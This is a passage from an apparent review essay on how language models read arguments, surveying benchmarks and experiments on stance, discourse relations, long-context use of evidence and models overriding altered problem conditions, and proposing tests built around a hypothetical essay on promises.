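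Other errors have more to do with the test than with the models. In 433 cases, models read a sentence as taking the opposite stance, often when it began with a word like "this" or "that". One such sentence starts "That's because pulling a gun out", and goes on to say that shooting back during a mass shooting makes things worse. The model received only this sentence and the topic, so it could not look up what "that" referred to, though Pietroń and colleagues count these cases as failures to use context.

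The direction of the errors also varied by topic. On the death penalty, 43% of the three models' errors were neutral sentences classified as opposition, while on marijuana the most common error (33%) was classifying a neutral sentence as support for legalisation. A bias towards the stance expected on each topic would produce this pattern, and length cannot be the cause because each text was one sentence long. On the death penalty, the bias matched the corpus, which has more than twice as many arguments against it as for it. But the arguments about marijuana are almost evenly divided, so the bias towards support doesn't reflect the comments in the corpus.

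### Relations between neighbouring passages

To follow an argument, a reader must recognise what each sentence does for the sentences around it, as well as which side it is on. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) combines 52 existing datasets that test this in different ways. In the largest task, a model receives two segments of a text, with some context, and must identify which of 17 relations holds between them, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. In one item, the first segment is "How do people look at and experience art?" and the second is a question about which elements of specific artworks they focus on. The correct answer is "conjunction", meaning that the second question is simply added to the first, although a reader could reasonably answer "elaboration".

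The strongest model tested, GPT-5-mini, scored between 36% and 57% on this task, depending on which theory of discourse the annotators had used. DeDisCo, a system with fewer than four billion parameters trained on such labels, scored between 65% and 83%. GPT-5-mini's scores are poor for a general model, given that the passages are often adjacent.

Part of the gap probably comes from the labels, because a trained system learns from thousands of examples how annotators use each one. Li and Carenini's test of the word "otherwise" shows how much this can matter. In one of their items, shortened here, "A respectful adaptation must consider local speech; otherwise, the series will fall flat", the word introduces a reason for doing what the first half recommends. In a camera review that praises the close-ups and "otherwise" finds the specifications limited, it marks an exception. GPT-5-mini chose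 the right label 36% of the time when the prompt gave only the names of the labels, 44% when it also gave definitions, and 72% when it gave an example of each. The sentences were the same every time, so the model could tell many of these uses apart once the prompt showed how the researchers used their labels.

Another task is to identify how two events in a news report are ordered in time. GPT-5-mini scored 43 on a dataset of events in the same or adjacent sentences and 37 on one that emphasises events further apart. The best systems trained for the task fell further, from 70 to 58. Distance seems to make the task harder, but these results don't suggest that it affects general models more than specialised ones.

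A model reading an online conversation must link each message to the one it answers. In one board-game chat, a player asks whether anyone has clay, then offers wheat and wood. Three other players reply that they have no clay, which answers the question, not the offer that follows it. On this dataset, GPT-5-mini scored 66 for finding the links and 39 when it also had to name the relation correctly, while the best trained system scored 78 and 61. Finding the links was easier than naming the relations, even though it is closer to following meso-level structure.

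Li and Carenini also gave the models the correct links and relations for the conversation so far before asking about each new message. Scores improved only modestly. If small errors accumulated and caused most of the later ones, removing the earlier errors should have helped much more. Most errors therefore seem to come from the individual judgments, at least in chats of this length.

The models did better at putting shuffled sentences back in order. In one five-sentence story, Tom lends his phone to a friend who keeps draining the battery, and the phone dies shortly after Tom gets it back. GPT-5-mini perfectly restored 76% of such stories, but only 18% of abstracts from the US National Science Foundation and 23% of film plots. The abstracts and plots are longer, and one misplaced sentence rules out a perfect score, so each sentence may not have been harder to place. Longer chains of thought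 reliably improved date arithmetic but didn't help on many of the other tasks.

### Pronouns and the limits of a supposition

Linguists can test suppositions in two sentences. "The farmer owns a donkey, and he beats it. It is a big one" reads normally. "If the farmer owns a donkey, he beats it. It is a big one" is odd, because the donkey exists only under the supposition, but the second sentence describes it as if it were real. The outcomes critique does something similar with page 4 of the promise essay.

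Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a test from pairs like this one in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*. They distinguish three levels of understanding: knowing what words mean (lexical), combining words into the meaning of a sentence (sentence), and combining successive sentences into a single picture that each new sentence updates (discourse). Their discourse level requires only two neighbouring sentences, so a model could do well at all three levels without being tested on how it connects sentences a page apart.

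The study asked 104 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two versions was more acceptable. For six smaller models from OpenAI and Meta, it compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words. The table shows how often each group preferred the version that linguistic theory predicts.

| Version that should be preferred | Version that should sound odd | People | GPT-4o | Six smaller models |
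|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest. | *Every* farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest. | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| The donkey sentences with *and*, as above | The donkey sentences with *if*, as above | 80% | 57% | 98% |
| The same | The donkey sentences with *whenever* in place of *if* | 65% | 23% | 97% |
| The farmer *owned* a cow. It was away on the meadow. | The farmer *didn't own* a cow. It was away on the meadow. | 82% | 76% | 70% |
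| There was *no* manuscript, *or* it was hidden by the librarian. | *Either* there was *a* manuscript, *or* it was hidden by the librarian. | 53% | 24% | 27% |

GPT-4o did much worse than people on sentences with "if" and "whenever", which are the most like a supposition in an argument. Smaller models did almost perfectly on the same sentences, but they did not have to answer a question, whereas GPT-4o had to work out what the researchers meant by "acceptable". This suggests that the method of testing made a large difference.

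When Zhu and colleagues put "in fact" before the sentence about the cow being away on the meadow, the smaller models' average preference for the correct version fell from 70% to 27%, although the phrase does not change whether there is a cow. People's preference fell only from 82% to 73%, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. The researchers conclude that models depend on particular words where people respond to the structure, which fits the smaller models on this item better than it fits GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not evidence about current systems.

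### The same documents at four levels

Comparing scores from separate studies is risky because the texts, models and questions all differ. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by drawing all its tasks from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in all six official UN languages. It tested twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

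At the word level, a model answers a multiple-choice question about one or two numbered paragraphs of a report, such as the year by which a UN programme aims to have changed gender norms. At the sentence level, the researchers remove nine or twelve sentences from a report, and the model has to put them back, choosing from a list that also includes one or two false sentences. At the paragraph level, the model writes the missing paragraphs itself, and at the document level it summarises or translates the whole report.

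| Level | Task | Measure | GPT-5 | Average of twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Question about one paragraph | % correct | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| Word | Question about two paragraphs | % correct | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Sentence | Put missing sentences back | % correct | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Paragraph | Write missing paragraphs | ROUGE-L | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Document | Summarise | ROUGE-L | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Document | Translate | BLEU | 35.3 | 16.9 |

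The table's scores generally fall as the unit of text grows. Li and colleagues conclude that models are strong at the word level and weak above it, but they warn against comparing the scores directly. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how many sequences of words an answer shares with a reference text, so a faithful summary in different words gets a low score. Even by these measures, the models did slightly better at summarising whole documents than at writing single paragraphs.

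That leaves the drop from about 73% on the questions to 21% on the missing sentences, both of which are scored as right or wrong. Guessing would score 25% on the questions and at most 10% on the sentences, which explains little of the drop. Other features of the task may explain more. The instructions told models not to write out a chain of thought, although writing things down helps with work like keeping track of a dozen gaps and a dozen candidates. Models also left many gaps empty. In English, GPT-5 filled 53% of the gaps correctly and left 17% empty, and Claude Sonnet 4 left 31% empty.

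The results by language are also hard to explain by structure alone. GPT-5 scored 53% in English but averaged about 26% in the other five languages, although the reports are sentence-by-sentence translations of each other and so share the same argument structure. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, had the highest overall score, 32.4%, even though it scored below GPT-5 on both kinds of question.

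Li and colleagues found that most wrong choices came from what they call local semantic crowding. Neighbouring sentences in a UN report often mention the same bodies, places and years, so several candidates seem to fit a gap. Models then tend to choose one that repeats nearby names or begins with a suitable connective, even if it serves the wrong purpose in the paragraph. In one report, a paragraph starts with cooperation inside individual countries and ends with a list of regional organisations such as the Council of Europe. The missing sentence, between these two parts, introduces regional initiatives. Most models filled the gap with the list, which is on topic but gives examples of initiatives the paragraph has not yet introduced.

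To classify the errors, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain the mistakes in gaps that more than half the models had got wrong, and people then checked the explanations. The most common explanation was that the model had neglected the sentence's role, often with a note that a connective or repeated word had misled it. The researchers' instructions made this explanation more likely, because GPT-5 and Gemini had to give it priority whenever only the correct sentence fitted the role.

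Some of the wrong answers are also defensible. One gap follows a sentence about a UN working group's first session, held from 7 to 18 April 2008. The correct answer is that the group adopted its report on Algeria, which it did on 16 April. Models often chose the sentence dating the review of Algeria to 14 April instead. Li and colleagues call this a redundant summary, but the review came before the report, and a careful person might well put the review first.

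One kind of mistake in the model-written paragraphs is very close to misreading an argument. A report recommends a policy, and the model writes that the policy is already in place. Li and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not count how often it happened.

### Whether models are strong locally

Models had difficulty even with short passages. The strongest models disagreed with annotators about roughly one UKP sentence in five, and sentences with a concession were prominent among their errors. These results do not support a clean division in which models read individual sentences well and lose track of an argument only over many pages.

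Pietroń and colleagues test whether a model can tell which side a sentence is on, and Li and Carenini test whether it can tell what one passage does for another. Like most of these tasks, theirs do not check locally whether a step follows. In the comment about birth control, for example, a model could correctly judge that a ban would follow from the premise but wrongly conclude that the commenter accepts the premise.

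A distinction between following an inference and recognising why a writer makes it fits this evidence better than a distinction between short and long texts. The evidence that models are good at inference comes mainly from other work, including the long mathematical proofs of 2026. Models can have trouble recognising a writer's purpose even within one sentence, and a long argument contains more places where this can happen.

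When a model wrongly writes that the promise essay ignores exceptions, it may have understood the concession on page 8 but failed to connect it with page 1, or it may have misread page 8, for instance by taking the drowning child as an objection that the author rejects. Giving the model page 8 alone and asking what the author concedes there would help distinguish these errors. The problem is specific to meso-level structure only if the model answers correctly from that page but goes wrong on the whole essay.

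The error rate on isolated sentences cannot be assumed to hold for an essay, because the surrounding text can correct a misreading or cause a new one. A reader has to guess the purpose of a one-sentence comment, while an essay usually gives several clues. For example, a reader who is unsure whether a view on page 4 is the author's own can see that she rejects it on page 5.

### Disputed labels and short passages

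All the scores depend on labels from people or a theory, and some of these labels are doubtful. Pietroń and colleagues had one annotator recheck 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the UKP labels. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline and sided with the model on 87 of the 442, so the other 355 still counted as the model's mistakes. Correcting the 87 labels would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on that topic from about 78% to about 82%. This was a small pilot, and nobody rechecked the sentences on which the model and the labels agreed, where both could be wrong.

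Agreement between annotators also varies widely. Li and Carenini report it as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is around 0.9 for some English collections, but only 0.58 for the board-game chats and between 0.41 and 0.66 for a Czech collection. Theory is no more reliable as a standard. When Zhu and colleagues continued the donkey sentences with "He also feeds it", people preferred the versions that are odd according to theory.

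The other limitation is length. The UKP corpus consists of single sentences, and Zhu and colleagues used pairs of them. MGAL has long documents, but the paragraph around a gap often contains much of what a reader needs to fill it. The closest example of a withdrawn claim in these collections is perhaps the label "correction" in a set of conversations between players building in the video game Minecraft. One player tells another to remove a brick on the edge, the other removes one from the corner, and the first replies, "Edge, rather than corner." This correction comes immediately after the mistake, whereas in the promise essay the writer corrects page 1 on page 8, without saying which sentence she is correcting.

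## Experiments that vary how much surrounding text a model reads

A model that reads page 8 of the promise essay correctly when given only that page may still misjudge the whole essay. Several researchers have made similar comparisons with other texts, keeping the relevant passage the same and changing the text around it. The best of these experiments also test separately whether the model can repeat the passage and whether it uses the passage.

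### Irrelevant text around a short problem

The simplest design puts irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays into short tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. In a separate request, they asked the model to repeat the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, repeated 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

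Adding blank spaces also hurt performance. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2. The model failed to check this claim against a nearby line in its own answer.

Du and colleagues then blocked Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, from attending to the inserted tokens. The models could read only the problem and the question, as in the short version, but these were further apart in the input. With 30,000 blocked tokens, scores still fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the task. The researchers connect this drop with training, which leaves models better adapted to some input positions than to others.

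Larger models from the same period lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic and at most about 3 on any other task, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on arithmetic. But a Claude model's score on four-option questions fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The published Claude results also repeat one row of numbers for two tasks, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not test whether the larger models could repeat the problems, so only the results for the small models separate retrieval from use.

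*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) made a similar comparison using newer models that write a chain of thought. The models solved mathematical Olympiad problems with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays placed before them. Accuracy fell for all five models when the extract was included. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped from 73.8% to 64.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five, dropped only from 82.8% to 80.3%. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote about 28,800 tokens per problem without the extract and 16,400 with it.

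Much of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from chains of thought by an older Qwen model and let it continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when they removed the irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of it came first. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning of Google's Gemma 4 31B raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the irrelevant Shakespeare text still in place, and to 71.8% without it. Checking can stop small errors from accumulating, but these models checked less, and less well, when their context contained more text.

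Both studies support the explanation that longer text makes models somewhat worse at everything, since the problems are only a few lines long. The problems also have right or wrong answers, whereas a critic often has to decide how much weight a passage deserves.

### One disclosure in a growing financial filing

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, directly measured how much weight a model gives to information it reads. For each of twelve American companies, they wrote a paragraph of bad news, such as a costly legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching, and inserted it into a short version of the company's annual report. They then lengthened the document from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, so the information about the company stayed the same.

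At each length, the model recommended buying, holding or selling the shares, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to "sell". They repeated this with five neutral paragraphs of equal length in place of the bad news. The influence of the disclosure at length ℓ is

influence(ℓ) = P(sell, with the disclosure) − average P(sell, with a neutral paragraph).

If a model gives "sell" a probability of 40% with the bad news and an average of 36.8% without it, the influence is 3.2 percentage points. Inserting any paragraph can shift a model's answer a little, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure these accidental shifts. These probabilities are not available for commercial models, so Liu and Liu instead had qwen3.8-max, Alibaba's commercial model, estimate the chance that the company would default within a year.

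| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (base version) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max (chance of default) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

*Influence of the disclosure in percentage points, with the unrelated text placed before the company's report.*

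In separate requests, Liu and Liu asked the models what the filing disclosed about the matter. The 9B model gave the correct facts for all twelve companies at every length. But from 32,000 tokens on, the disclosure changed its recommendation no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, so the model could still retrieve the disclosure but had stopped integrating it. Qwen3.8-max could also still retrieve the disclosure, and its score for complete answers fell only from 0.77 at the shortest length to 0.74 at the longest.

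Unlike the request for a recommendation, however, the retrieval question mentioned the matter, and that cue may explain part of the difference. The same is true of the promise essay, where asking whether the author discusses cases in which a life is at stake points the reader towards page 8.

Liu and Liu conclude that the decline comes later in more capable models but still occurs. The 27B model still shows a clear effect at 128,000 tokens, about as large as the 9B model's at 2,000. But its response had already fallen by three quarters by 8,000 tokens and fell no further after that, which is hard to describe as a delay. The evidence of any decline in qwen3.8-max is weak. Its influence falls by about half in the table, but with only twelve companies the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

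The researchers also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near default. From the mildest version to the worst, the 9B model's probability of selling rose by 23 points at 2,000 tokens but by only 4 at 128,000. At the longer length it still put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 93% at the shorter one, so it still distinguished worse news from bad news, but the difference hardly affected its probability of selling. For qwen3.8-max, the rise shrank only from 35.8 to 31.5 points.

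Google's low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also failed to retrieve some facts at 128,000 tokens, finding them for seven of twelve companies. In a result that fits no pattern, the bad news reduced the tendency to sell in the 9B model further trained as an assistant when the unrelated text came first, and increased it when that text came last. The main 9B results come from the base version, which few people would use as an analyst, and the study includes no GPT or Claude model.

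Liu and Liu also removed disclosures from twenty real filings. In a short excerpt, the disclosure moved the 27B model's recommendation by 3.7 points, though the margin of error just included zero. In the complete filing, it moved the recommendation by 0.0 points, and the model could still state the disclosed facts in all twenty cases. This test is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret, because a complete filing contains other facts about the company that might reasonably make one paragraph matter less.

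### Changing how the disclosure reaches the decision

In the 9B model, the distance between the disclosure and the question seems to explain little of the loss. In a document of 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made almost no difference. When the disclosure stayed 1,000 tokens away and the document grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the disclosure's influence fell by 0.8 points. Du and colleagues likewise found that scores fell with length when the problem was right next to the question.

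Liu and Liu intervened inside the model to find out how the disclosure influences the decision. Some layers of Qwen3.5 use ordinary attention, which can look up any earlier token. Others compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size, which is more like the small buffer in Kintsch and van Dijk's account of human reading. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from a neutral document, about 65% of the disclosure's influence disappeared, even though the model could still look up the text. When they put a summary that included the disclosure into a neutral document, 44% of the influence appeared there. Blocking all lookup of the disclosure removed 44 to 48% of its influence. Both the summary and lookup matter, at least in this model and at the 2,000 tokens used in these tests. At 128,000 tokens, the parts of the attention mechanism that had singled out the disclosure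 did so at only a few per cent of their earlier strength.

The researchers then tried different ways of preparing the same 9B model for its decision.

| What the model has when it decides | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The filing | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Its own notes on each part of the filing, without the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The filing, then the disclosure repeated word for word | 0.2 | 1.3 |
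| The filing, then a weaker model's answer about the disclosure | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| The filing, then its own answer about the disclosure | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| The filing, then the researchers' answer about the disclosure | 16.5 | 8.8 |

*Influence of the disclosure in percentage points.*

Taking notes in chunks failed because the notes left out the disclosure. At 2,000 tokens, where the document fitted into a single chunk, the notes omitted the disclosure in all 24 cases. The model copied facts such as revenue and cash from the start of the text until it reached its word limit. Someone who summarised the promise essay page by page under a tight word limit could leave out the drowning child example in the same way, and anyone reading only the notes could not recover the concession.

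A short answer to a direct question about the disclosure worked far better than a copy of the passage in the same place. Answers written by the model worked about as well as those written by the researchers. An entry in a commitment record, such as "withdrawn on page 8", would be a restatement of this kind. The answers differed from the copy in length, wording and focus, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

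The experiment also doesn't show whether the restatement corrected the model's judgment or led it to give the disclosure too much weight. At 2,000 tokens, the disclosure's influence rose to four times its original size, but nobody knows how much one paragraph should change an investment recommendation. Asking about the disclosure also reveals to the model that it is important, which a critic reading an unfamiliar essay would have to find out.

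More reasoning did not help qwen3.8-max. With reasoning off, the disclosure raised the model's estimate of default by 6.1 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.1 points at 128,000 tokens. With reasoning at its highest setting, the disclosure raised the estimate by 2.0 and 0.2 points, respectively.

### Claims from health videos, with and without their surroundings

The text around a claim is often relevant to it, so reading more of that text might help a model label the claim. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims from 60 YouTube videos on subjects such as weight-loss drugs and fasting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim's topic and its stance (whether it describes a benefit, a harm or neither). It also labelled six other properties, including the kind of evidence behind the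 claim, the speaker's certainty, and the claim's purpose, such as explaining, telling a story or selling something.

The model received each claim alone, with the two claims before it and the two after it, in a batch of eight, with an outline of the video, or with the full transcript. The table gives the percentage of the model's labels that matched the human annotators' labels.

| Judgment | Alone | Two neighbours each side | Batch of eight | Outline | Full transcript |
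|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 69.7 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 71.9 | 69.3 |
| Stance | 85.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| Certainty | 93.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Evidence | 79.6 | 77.8 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 44.4 |
| Evidence, with added rules | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Purpose | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Purpose, with added rules | 59.9 | 82.1 | 60.9 | 62.4 | 57.7 |

The model did not need the whole transcript for any judgment in the table. It labelled topic and stance best in batches, possibly because it could compare the claims. It needed no context to label evidence and certainty. It labelled purpose much better when it saw the neighbouring claims, but only after the researchers added rules from their own discussions of disputed labels. This improvement is doubtful evidence that context helps. A batch of eight contains most of the same neighbours and gave almost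 no improvement, so the rules may have suited only one format of the question.

Certainty is the closest thing here to a claim's status, and it includes a label for claims the speaker attributes to someone else. The model did well on certainty without context because the claim itself usually contains the sign, as in "Joe says TRT helps him stay strong physically", where TRT is testosterone replacement therapy. Nilizadeh and colleagues had also replaced pronouns with the names they stood for, so even an isolated claim included some of its context. Page 4 of the promise essay has no such sign, and its status depends on page 3.

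The videos last 90 seconds on average, so a typical transcript is a few hundred words. That is too short for length, in Du and colleagues' sense, to explain why the transcript hurt the model's performance so much. The model may have labelled the evidence in the whole video instead of the evidence for one claim.

### Scattered evidence and newer models

A critic of the promise essay must combine passages that lie several pages apart. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scattering matters for newer models. They collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. For each question they calculated dispersion, the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last passages needed for the answer. Scores fell sharply with length when the needed passages were widely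 scattered but stayed fairly stable when they were close together.

The average effects were small. Within the same task, the predicted score was lower by 1.7 points when length was fairly high rather than fairly low, by 1.1 points for the same difference in dispersion, and by 1.6 points for the number of dependent reasoning steps. These are correlations in existing questions, and questions with scattered evidence may also be harder in other ways.

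Text length can also hide the effect of the number of reasoning steps. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), longer proofs at first came with longer texts, and the statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the models' difficulty to length. The researchers then gave models the same text for short and long proofs. Accuracy still fell as the number of steps rose, and when the number of steps was the same, accuracy was lower with more text.

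The best recent models sometimes score only slightly lower when they see extra pages. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares a model's answers about long visual documents when it sees only the pages it needs and when it sees three pages chosen by a search system. When those three included every necessary page, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the necessary pages alone. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost 26 and 20 points, and in 87% of these errors they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. This supports the view that extra text is becoming less of a problem for models, though two or three pages are a mild test.

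*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that models benefited less from evidence inside a long artificial text than from evidence by itself. But on more realistic questions, they often did better with the full text than with passages chosen by a search system, which could miss a necessary link. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), however, reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained only about 1.5% from having more than 20 documents.

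### Removing a concession and reversing an argument

A perfect reader would ignore the filler added in these experiments, but a reader of an argument has to consider every page, because any page may change the status of an earlier claim. A model that found one relevant sentence and disregarded everything else would do very well on a mathematics problem preceded by Shakespeare, but it would write the exceptions critique of the promise essay. Related text may also interfere more than filler does. When Liu and Liu lengthened the document with other companies' bad news, the disclosure's influence on qwen3.8-max became negative at 8,000 tokens (−4.3 points).

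Researchers could adapt Liu and Liu's method to test this by writing three versions of page 8 of the promise essay. In the first, the author describes the drowning child and concedes that the promise does not bind. In the second, she describes the child in the same words but insists that the promise still binds. The third replaces the child with a neutral paragraph of equal length. Page 11 would have to end with a sentence that suits all three versions, such as "That is what I think a promise asks of us", because stating the narrower thesis there would reveal the answer.

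The model would then rate, from 0 to 100, how far it agrees with the critique "On this author's view, you must keep your lunch appointment and leave the child." The critique is wrong about the version with the concession and right about the other two. The influence of the concession is the average rating for the other two versions minus the rating for the version with the concession. The correct value is close to 100, whereas the influence of a financial disclosure has no correct value. In separate requests, the model would say what the author says about the child, to test retrieval, and whether the conclusion on page 5 follows from its premises, to test local reasoning.

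Suppose a model shows an influence of 80 when it reads only pages 1 and 8, and 30 when it reads the whole essay. To test whether length causes the drop, researchers could repeat the test on two longer copies, one with the ten pages on contract law suggested earlier and one with ten pages of further suppositions and withdrawals. If influence fell more in the second copy, and performance on the local checks fell by about the same amount in both, that would point to changes of status.

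Reordering the argument would test the same ability without adding any text. In one essay, the author begins by allowing no exceptions to keeping promises and later accepts the case of the child as an exception. In the other, she begins by accepting that exception and later decides she was wrong. Both essays contain the same claims and nearly the same words, but the author ends with opposite views. A model that always answers from the opening page would get both wrong, and one that always answers that promises have no exceptions would get only the second right.

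Shuffling sentences at random would be a poor substitute, and its effects vary. In *eTracer* (2026), it lowered a trained model's score for detecting contradictions by 21.1%. But in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), shuffling the lines of a chain of thought did not change how often gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 extracted the right answer on a set of hard science questions. A single line may often be enough to reveal the answer, so the questions about the two essays must depend on which claim came last.

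Each model would also have to pass the short version first. If the concession has no influence when the model reads only pages 1 and 8, then finding no influence in the full essay is not evidence about the effect of length or structure. Liu and Liu had this problem with their 9B model, which did not respond to the real disclosures even in short excerpts.

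## Experiments on why models settle on a preferred reading

A model that gives page 8 of the promise essay too little weight might describe the author as undecided or as contradicting herself. If it instead keeps reporting that she defends promises without exception, something is probably biasing it towards that reading. It may favour the reading because the essay resembles many others that allow no exceptions. It may also settle on an interpretation at page 1 and fit the later pages to it. A request for a critique could have the same effect, because the person asking wants a fault, and overlooking exceptions is a standard fault to find in a moral theory.

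Any of these causes could produce the exceptions critique on its own, so a single misreading isn't enough to tell which caused it. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, with texts much simpler than an essay.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the solver works out how a population grows when every pair keeps producing new pairs. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One model treated the pair as only temporarily infertile and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the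 statement as a typing error.

In both cases the model had read the condition and overridden it. To distinguish this from missing the condition, the researchers had another model judge whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each chain of thought took the change into account. They then calculated accuracy only for the attempts that did. The table gives the results for 80 altered puzzles, with each model's long chain of thought off and on.

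| Model | Noticed the condition: off | On | Correct when it noticed: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen models identified the condition more often, but when they did, they answered correctly only about half as often as with reasoning off. This closely resembles retrieval without integration, but in texts of only a few lines. Gemini's results hardly changed, so long reasoning does not necessarily cause the problem.

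The models may reasonably have treated the altered conditions as typing errors, since people do make them. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow it as written. On altered competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy after noticing the altered condition rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, compared with 75% on the original problems. Suspected typing errors therefore explain only part of the gap. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers warn that the results may not extend beyond mathematics and puzzles.

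*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of 30 real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

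The study also links the errors to memorisation, which the researchers tested by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. On altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that no trick was needed, but each of the other models looked for one in more than a third of its answers. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the instructions limited explanations to one sentence. Current models that reason before answering may do better, although the Qwen results are a reason not to assume so.

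*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for literature. Its tests of literary and linguistic analysis include altered versions of famous passages. Models repeatedly offered a familiar interpretation without attending to the wording, and missed some of the alterations. A model with this habit could miss the word "ordinarily" in the version of the promise essay whose author narrows her thesis without saying so.

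### Moral arguments without the source text

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of the promise essay. The researchers used a model to extract arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by duties and rights) and virtue ethics. A reviewer discarded about a third of the arguments. The tested models received the premises and the relevant passage and had to supply the conclusion, or received the conclusion and had to supply the premises.

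Another model compared their answers with the reference answers and calculated F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a tested model's claims that were right with the share of the right claims that it found. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

One experiment removed the source passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores should have fallen if models were working out the conclusion from the passage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, depending on what else the question contained. When the question named the moral theory, removing the passage raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.54 to 0.68. The Claude models' scores changed only slightly, with both increases and decreases. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models reconstruct these well-known arguments from memory, and that the passage sometimes distracts them.

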